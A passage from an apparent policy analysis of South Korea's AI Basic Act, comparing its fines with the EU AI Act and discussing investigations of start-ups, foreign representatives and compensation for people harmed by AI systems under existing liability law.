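The user threshold can miss foreign companies that evaluate many people for few customers. Suppose a foreign hiring platform has 2,000 Korean employers as customers and ranks three million applicants a year. On the ministry's reading, the employers are the users, so the platform has a few thousand users at most. If its revenue is also below the limits, it needs no representative. The last threshold would apply only after the ministry had fined the company for ignoring an order sent abroad. A threshold based on the number of people an AI system evaluates would suit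 high-impact AI better.

Appointing a representative may also achieve little if that person knows nothing about the product. Korean privacy law once let foreign companies name unrelated third parties as their representatives, a practice one lawmaker described as "formal" compliance. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that lawmakers changed the law in 2025 to require a foreign company with a Korean unit to appoint that unit as its representative and supervise its work. The same rule would be useful under the AI Basic Act for a group whose Korean subsidiary is separate from the company that supplies the AI.

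### Why critics call the Act weak

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the main duties on high-risk AI. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. For banned uses of AI, the limits are €35 million or 7%. The table compares the maximum fines for high-risk AI with the Korean maximum, which is about €18,000.

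| Worldwide turnover | South Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million (small firm) | €18,000 | €60,000 |
| €200 million | €18,000 | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €18,000 | €60 million |

For the largest company in the table, the EU's maximum fine is more than 3,000 times Korea's. Neither law currently leads to fines over hiring or lending tools, in the EU's case because it has postponed its rules for these systems.

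Min calls the Korean fine "nominal" and the Act largely an empty shell. He quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". He calls the grace period "multi-year", although the ministry had not yet set its length and later promised only that it would last at least one year. His main point has held up well, because the fine itself poses almost no threat to large companies.

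He expects meaningful oversight to come from privacy law instead. The privacy commission can fine companies a percentage of their revenue, which is a stronger deterrent for a bank. But privacy law covers only systems that process personal data, so it does little about an AI controller that adjusts chlorine or reactor cooling. For those systems, the AI Basic Act's small fine is supplemented mainly by each sector's safety laws.

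The critics pay less attention to stop orders than to fines, though the orders could give the Act more force. Lawmakers could strengthen them without raising maximum fines to EU levels, for example by adding a daily penalty for as long as a company ignores an order. At 5 million won a day, the total would exceed the current maximum fine within a week.

### Why small firms still find it heavy

In November 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) summarised the two sides of the debate as "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness". Both sides can have a point, partly because the maximum fine is the same for every firm. A fine of €18,000 is 0.9% of turnover for the smallest firm in the table and 0.0009% for the largest.

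Start-ups worry at least as much about investigations as about fines. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported the fear that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. If two people at a six-person company spend three weeks finding documents and answering questions, the company loses a third of its labor for that time. Customers may leave even if the ministry finds nothing wrong. And because a complaint can trigger an investigation, a competitor could file a complaint to cause trouble.

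The ministry responded by planning exceptions to investigations in the Decree, and it included them in its September 2025 proposals. Asia Economy objected that the exceptions lacked clear criteria, and Park notes that in October 2025 BSA asked the government to clarify how the investigative powers would work. Requiring some evidence before officials visit a company would deal with most malicious complaints, but the requirement should be low because a rejected applicant cannot examine the system she is complaining about.

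ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises "blunt regulatory triggers" and recommends that the ministry avoid undue burdens. Asia Economy reported that Hwang cited ITIF's concerns at a parliamentary audit and proposed giving companies time to correct a breach before fining them. The Act already gives companies this time for Article 34 duties, through orders. Her proposal would therefore mainly affect the two breaches that can be fined without an order, which are the easiest to avoid.

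Small firms' fairest complaint is about the cost of complying, which doesn't depend on the size of the fine. A start-up has to produce much the same plans and records as a large company, but has fewer people to write them. Standard forms and free technical help would reduce that cost, while a longer grace period would only delay it.

### Compensation for people the AI harms

Fines go to the state, so they do not help a patient misdiagnosed by an AI system or an applicant wrongly rejected by one. Jung Jun-hwa, the National Assembly researcher, told the November seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with redress and damages, 김 reported. He wants lawmakers to discuss how to connect the Act with existing liability law and insurance.

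Korea still has no separate AI liability law, although lawmakers received a bill for one in February 2023, which Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023) translates. None of the amending bills that 안 described this summer would create a right to compensation.

Injured people therefore have to rely on ordinary law. Under the Civil Act, they generally have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused them a loss. The Product Liability Act is easier on claimants because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault, and because courts presume a defect in some circumstances. It covers death, injury and damage to property other than the product itself.

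How well this works depends on the harm:

| Person harmed | Best claim under existing law | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resident made ill by the dosing controller | Product liability against the manufacturer, or a claim against the city | Whether software sold without a device counts as a product |
| Customer refused a loan because of someone else's late payments | Damages under privacy or credit law | Proving how much the refusal cost her |
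| Applicant whom a biased tool ranked too low | Fault or discrimination under general law | Proving the bias, and that she would have got the job |

The first difficulty is that the Product Liability Act defines a product as a movable thing. A physical controller with software inside fits that definition, but it is doubtful whether an online service does. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software. Korea could make the same change without amending the AI Basic Act.

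If a company mishandles the loan customer's personal data in breach of privacy law, the company has to prove that it was not at fault. The job applicant usually gets this help only if she can also show a breach of privacy law. Even if she proves that the tool wrongly excluded her from the 20 interviews, her chance of getting the job might have been only one in 20. On a salary of 40 million won, her expected loss for the first year would then be 2 million won. A lawyer could easily cost more than that, although a court might add damages for distress.

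The AI Basic Act can help such claims indirectly. A company that had no human supervision would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care, and its records may show what it knew. Korean courts can order a party to produce documents, but the claimant usually has to identify them first. She can at least learn from the published summary that a risk plan exists.

An official investigation would help her more, because the ministry can collect evidence that she cannot. During the grace period, however, she will usually not get one.

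Jung's suggestion of insurance would work best for physical injuries. Insurers already know how to value them, and compulsory car insurance pays people hurt in accidents without making them wait for a dispute over the software to be settled. Lost jobs and refused loans are harder to insure because the losses are uncertain and many victims never find out about them. For these losses, it would help more to give claimants the same advantage as the loan customer, by making an operator that had neglected its Article 34 duties prove that the neglect did not cause the harm.
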